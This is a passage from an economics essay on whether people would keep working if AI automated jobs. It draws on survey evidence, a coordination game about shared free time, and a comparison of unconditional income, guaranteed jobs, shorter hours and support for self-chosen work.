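$U$ is the worker's wellbeing as a function of income, time worked and the non-monetary benefits of work, in that order. $T$ is income from other sources, $w\ell$ is the wage multiplied by time worked, and $a$ stands for benefits such as companionship and meaning. Suppose two people each earn $50,000 a year. One hates the job and would give it up for $40,000, while the other loves it and would need $70,000. Replacing their wages in full would leave the first better off and the second worse off, and for some people no sum would be enough.

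Korinek and Juelfs cite Gallup figures showing that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide are not engaged at work, and infer that most of them would accept less than their wage to stop working. This inference is hasty because a bored clerk may still value being someone with a job, and the German retirement study suggests that this status can matter a good deal.

People can also misjudge what work does for them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a hard worker who believes that work is essential to his happiness but would be happier spending more time with his family. They also describe a lonely person who lets the days pass but would be happier in a job with regular hours. In their model, a government that knew everyone's true interests would pay a subsidy $s$ for work:

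$$s = \frac{\bar{\alpha}\,\bar{x}'(\bar{a}) + \alpha x'(a) - \hat{\alpha} x'(\hat{a})}{u'(c)}$$

The first term in the numerator is how much other people benefit when this person works a little more. The second is the non-monetary benefit to the worker, and the third is the worker's estimate of that benefit. Dividing by $u'(c)$, the value of a little more consumption, converts the result into money. If an hour of work brought someone company and structure worth $5, but the person thought they were worth $2, the subsidy would be $3 an hour. For the hard worker who overrates his job, the subsidy would be negative, so the government would tax his work.

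The formula shows when overriding a choice could be justified, but no government can observe the difference between $\alpha$ and $\hat{\alpha}$. Korinek and Juelfs recognize that people disagree about what work is good for, and that letting some people impose their view on others conflicts with individual freedom.

### What people say they want

Most Americans with an opinion say they would keep working if they were rich. The General Social Survey's *richwork* question, which dates from 1973, is whether people would continue to work if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. In 2024, 65 percent of those who chose an answer said they would continue (872 people, against 461 who said they would stop). The share was also 65 percent in 1974, peaked at 77 percent in 1980 and was lowest in 2021, at 62 percent. Some people have answered online since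 2021, and not having to tell an interviewer may make it easier for them to admit that they would quit.

This seems to conflict with the reasons people give for working now. Verasight's *Most Americans say they work mainly for the money* (2025) reports that in January 2025, 55 percent of 1,000 Americans said they went to work to make money, and only 17 percent said they liked their status at work. Among people aged 50 and over who were working or looking for work, AARP found that 39 percent gave basic living expenses as their main reason and 10 percent gave enjoyment. But a person can work for the money and still not want to stop, and needing the pay may just be the first reason that comes to mind.

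People may also overestimate how much they will want to work. Money reports that 75 percent of American workers planned to work during retirement, but only 29 percent of retirees in 2025 had worked for pay since retiring. The two groups belong to different generations, and some retirees may have wanted to work but been too ill or unable to find a job. In a Gallup poll, 58 percent of employed Americans planned to work part time at retirement age. Of all employed respondents, 36 percent said they would want to and 21 percent said they would have to. A choice between continuing and stopping work leaves out the part-time option.

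In polls, guaranteed jobs are usually more popular than a guaranteed income, but the margin depends on how the options are described. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, in which 52 percent preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39 percent preferred one with a guaranteed income. The jobs were described as having shorter hours and better conditions, so people who chose them were partly choosing less work. All the participants had internet access, and two-thirds were under 35.

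In North America, 47 percent chose jobs and 41 percent chose income. The gap was wider in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), where 54 percent of Americans said government should prioritize creating jobs if AI caused job losses, and 17 percent chose direct income support. The question favored jobs by describing them as "good-paying" and the income as enough for "basic needs". It also concerned workers who had lost jobs in something like today's economy. Blue Rose had earlier polled 12,000 Americans about a world where machines do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that fewer than 30 percent welcomed being free to pursue their interests, even among younger people and nonvoters, who liked the idea most.

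People who want guaranteed jobs may not be satisfied with the jobs they have. In the global survey, 67 percent said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27 percent said it met their own standard for a good job. Perrigo (2026) adds in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* that 40 percent expected machines to take over their job within ten years, and only 21 percent thought this should happen.

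Workers are more welcoming of automation when the question is about tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 1,500 American workers consider job security and how much they enjoyed particular tasks in their own jobs, then rate how much they wanted AI to do those tasks completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Average ratings were above the midpoint for 46 percent of 844 tasks, but reached 4 or more for only 7 percent. In 69 percent of the responses at or above the midpoint, workers said that automation would free their time for more valuable work. They apparently wanted to get rid of parts of their jobs, but were not asked whether they would give up the whole job if the pay continued.

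What people say they want from AI can change when they are asked a follow-up question. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 about what they hoped AI would do for them. Many began with productivity, then talked about family or rest when Claude asked what being more productive would allow. A Colombian office worker said AI had let them cook with their mother "instead of finishing tasks". After the interviews, Claude classified 19 percent of users as mainly wanting to do better work and 11 percent as mainly wanting free time. All of them already used AI, often for work. Many people's main wish for AI is unrelated to how much they work. Among nearly 52,000 Americans whom Anthropic (2026) surveyed in late 2025, the most common hope was for cures for diseases such as cancer, which 48 percent put in their top three.

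### Why preferences depend on what others do

The General Social Survey question is about one person becoming rich while everyone else goes on working. That differs from a society in which nobody needs to work, because free time is worth more when friends are free too, and people lose less respect for being idle when idleness is common. So everyone could keep working even though each person would prefer that everyone stopped.

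Suppose Ana and Ben are friends who both have enough to live on, and each decides whether to work on Fridays. A Friday at work is worth 4 points to either of them. A Friday off is worth 6 points to each if they spend it together. Someone who takes Friday off alone gets only 2 points and also loses 1 point of standing. Each cell shows Ana's result first, then Ben's.

| | Ben works | Ben takes Friday off |
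|---|---|---|
| Ana works | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
| Ana takes Friday off | 1, 4 | 6, 6 |

If Ben works, Ana does better by working too, since 4 beats 1. Ben is in the same position, so both keep working, although both would gain 2 points if they stopped together. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their behavior would conclude that they preferred work. Ana would take the day off only if she thought it likely enough that Ben would join her. If $p$ is the chance that he will, she needs:

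$$6p + 1(1 - p) > 4, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.6$$

Removing the stigma would not be enough, because a Friday off alone would still be worth only 2. More income might not be enough either. If it made Friday's pay matter less, so that a day at work was worth 3, Ana would take the day off if she thought the chance of Ben doing the same was above 40 percent, but she would still work if she expected him to work. A public holiday would solve the problem for Ana and Ben by giving them the same day off. But a third friend, Cara, loves her job and values a Friday there at 8, so she would lose 2 points even if she spent the holiday with them.

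The example also suggests why a partly automated economy could be worse for some people than either the present one or a fully automated one. If a machine takes Ben's job but leaves Ana's, he falls from 4 to 1. If machines take both jobs and the friends keep their incomes, both rise to 6.

The numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that free time works somewhat like this. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim 2014) used two data sets with more than half a million respondents to compare how Americans felt on different days. Employed people felt better at weekends and worse when the working week began. Unemployed people's moods rose and fell in much the same way, although they had no job to take a break from. Young and Lim attribute this largely to company, since both groups spent much more time with other people at weekends. They call time a network good because free time, like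 a telephone, is more useful when more people have it.

Unemployed people may also feel better on weekends because they face less stigma when nobody expects them to be at work. Either way, the improvement depends on whether other people are working. ScienceBlog reports that unemployed people still had very low wellbeing overall, so giving everyone the same days off would probably remove only part of the harm of unemployment.

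For people with jobs, relief from work also matters. *How was the Weekend?* analyzes polls of American workers from 2008 to 2012 and finds that full-time workers' emotions improved more on weekends than part-time workers' did, except for sadness. It attributes the weekend effects to trust and social relations at work and to time with people outside work.

Marginal Revolution's *Coordination Failure in Work and Leisure Makes People Poor and Unhappy* (2016) takes Young and Lim's results as evidence that people fail to coordinate their time. The weekend already partly solves this problem, but some people must staff the hospitals, buses and restaurants while others meet. Machines could take over some of those shifts, which would let more people share the same days off.

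### Four ways to arrange work and income

Every way of arranging work and income overrides somebody's preferences, because people want different things and one person's choice affects another's. The table compares four such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Preferences it serves | Preferences it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional income | To choose between leisure, unpaid activity and whatever paid work remains | To have a job when no employer offers one, or to share free time with people who are still at work |
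| Guaranteed jobs | To earn a living and have a recognized role | To live without a job, if the income depends on taking one |
| Shorter hours for all | To keep a job and be free when others are | To work long hours, for the pay or for pleasure |
| Support for self-chosen production | To make things, care for people or hunt in one's own way | To spend time on something the program does not count |

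Korinek and Juelfs favor an unconditional income if human labor becomes worth less than it costs to live. People who enjoy working could keep working, and nobody would have to spend their time producing something of little value. As long as employers still need people, the income would also help those with jobs, because workers who can afford to quit can hold out for better pay and conditions.

There is fairly good evidence that money does not make most people stop working. Swedish lottery winners mostly kept working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, whose work Big Think describes, found that Alaska's yearly cash dividend did not reduce employment but did increase part-time work, though the dividend is far too small to live on. The evidence that money alone keeps people well is weaker, since cash did little for the mood of the Rohingya refugees. Korinek and Juelfs suggest presenting the end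 of work as humanity's well-earned retirement. This might help people who had worked for decades, as it seems to have helped the Germans, but a 20-year-old could hardly feel they had earned it.

People's views on cash also depend on who would otherwise spend it. In the global survey, 57 percent wanted free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10 percent wanted direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but do not trust governments to provide them. An income from a government or an AI company would also be at risk, because recipients would depend on the payer's goodwill.

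Guaranteed jobs have the best experimental support. Work improved wellbeing in trials in the Rohingya camps and in Marienthal, and people in both were free to refuse it. But the trials were small, most of the evidence covers a few months, and participants had few other ways to earn money or respect. The results do not show that compulsory jobs would help people who would rather do something else.

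Some people would make the jobs compulsory because they think idleness corrupts, but opinions vary widely. In the global survey, one participant wrote that guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence". Of the people asked about this statement, 75 percent of those in Indonesia agreed, compared with 10 percent of Buddhist participants. A government could avoid taking sides by paying everyone a basic income and offering jobs on top. Because nobody would need a job to survive, the number of people who took one would be much better evidence of how many want to work than any survey.

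Shorter hours for everyone would do the most to solve Ana and Ben's problem, provided people had the same hours off. If every worker had a four-day week but picked a free weekday at random, two friends would have the same weekday off only one time in five. IZA World of Labor's *The timing of work* notes that workers prefer consecutive days off, and that a four-day week makes these easier to arrange and saves a day's commuting. The weekend studies support the idea only indirectly, because they compare days of the week, not weeks of different lengths.

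A single limit on working hours would also suit some regions badly. In the global survey, people in wealthier regions preferred less work to more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa strongly preferred higher earnings. Sharing out work also requires that some work remain, so it suits the coming decades better than a fully automated economy.

Supporting self-chosen production would mean paying people to do work that they value but that markets reward poorly. The Cree hunters' program has done this since 1976, and more people hunted intensively in its first years. That is encouraging, but the Cree already had a way of life they wanted to keep, and someone who has spent twenty years in an office may not. Eligibility rules can also override the choices they are meant to support. Under the Cree program, a family head who wanted to spend only 100 days a year in the bush did not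 qualify.

Craft and care are also difficult to support because they can involve other people. A potter can enjoy making bowls that nobody buys, but being needed requires a customer. The Kuninjku artist Balang stopped painting when his sales fell. Care involves a second person whose preferences matter just as much, so paying people to look after their parents would respect the parents' wishes only if they wanted their children's help. No trial has compared support tied to an activity with the same money paid unconditionally, so nobody knows how much the tie adds.

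### Jobs that people want a human to do

Some jobs might survive full automation because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs could satisfy customers while giving workers a role that nobody had to invent for them.

Three conditions would have to hold. Customers must be able to tell a person from a machine, which may be hard if a machine, such as a robot priest, hides what it is. They must still prefer the person even if the machine does the job as well or better. And they must have enough income to pay for the service.

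Quinnipiac University (2026) provides some evidence on the second condition. In its survey, 81 percent of Americans said they would want both AI and a human to read medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate, while 14 percent would want only a human and 3 percent only AI. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI, and distrust may fade as patients see good results. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people should insist on humans in such cases. If machines drove more safely or judged more fairly, keeping a person in the job would cause avoidable deaths or send innocent people to prison. The case for human work is stronger where mistakes harm nobody and people value the fact that a human made the thing, as with a portrait or a song from a friend.

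Under the third condition, the number of these jobs depends on how society shares the output of its machines. Suppose 100 people have a combined income of $5 million a year and spend a fifth of it on services they want from one another. That $1 million would pay 20 of them $50,000 each for full-time work, or all 100 of them $10,000 each for about one day's work a week. If most of the gains went to the machines' owners and the 100 people had only $1 million, spending a fifth of it would support just four full-time jobs at the same pay.

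Guaranteed jobs face a harder objection than nostalgic jobs do, because a government might have to invent tasks that nobody wants done. A woman paid to file papers that a machine has already filed would know that her work was pointless, and so would her neighbors. She might get a schedule and colleagues, but not the standing that foragers earned by bringing home food. A job avoids this objection if someone would choose the human's work even when free to choose the machine's, as with a gardener whom residents ask for by name.

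The refugee trial is partial evidence against the objection, because the workers benefited even though their task's usefulness to the community seems to have mattered little. Pay for a pointless job might likewise make people feel valuable to their families, but probably only while their families believed that someone needed the work. Researchers could check this by asking people in guaranteed jobs what they think of their tasks. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) reports how pointless 202 workers in ordinary jobs found their tasks and whether they wanted AI to take them over. It would make little sense to automate pointless tasks in existing jobs and then invent new pointless tasks to keep people busy.

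Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them during the transition. In the long run they expect society to find better ways to provide company, structure and meaning, though they think it may take a new generation to embrace a life without work. But people who had never had a job might be content without one either because it suited them or because they didn't know what they were missing, and it would be hard to tell which. The same doubt applies to the foragers' modest wants. Keeping some real jobs open to anyone who wanted to try them would let people find out whether they preferred to work.
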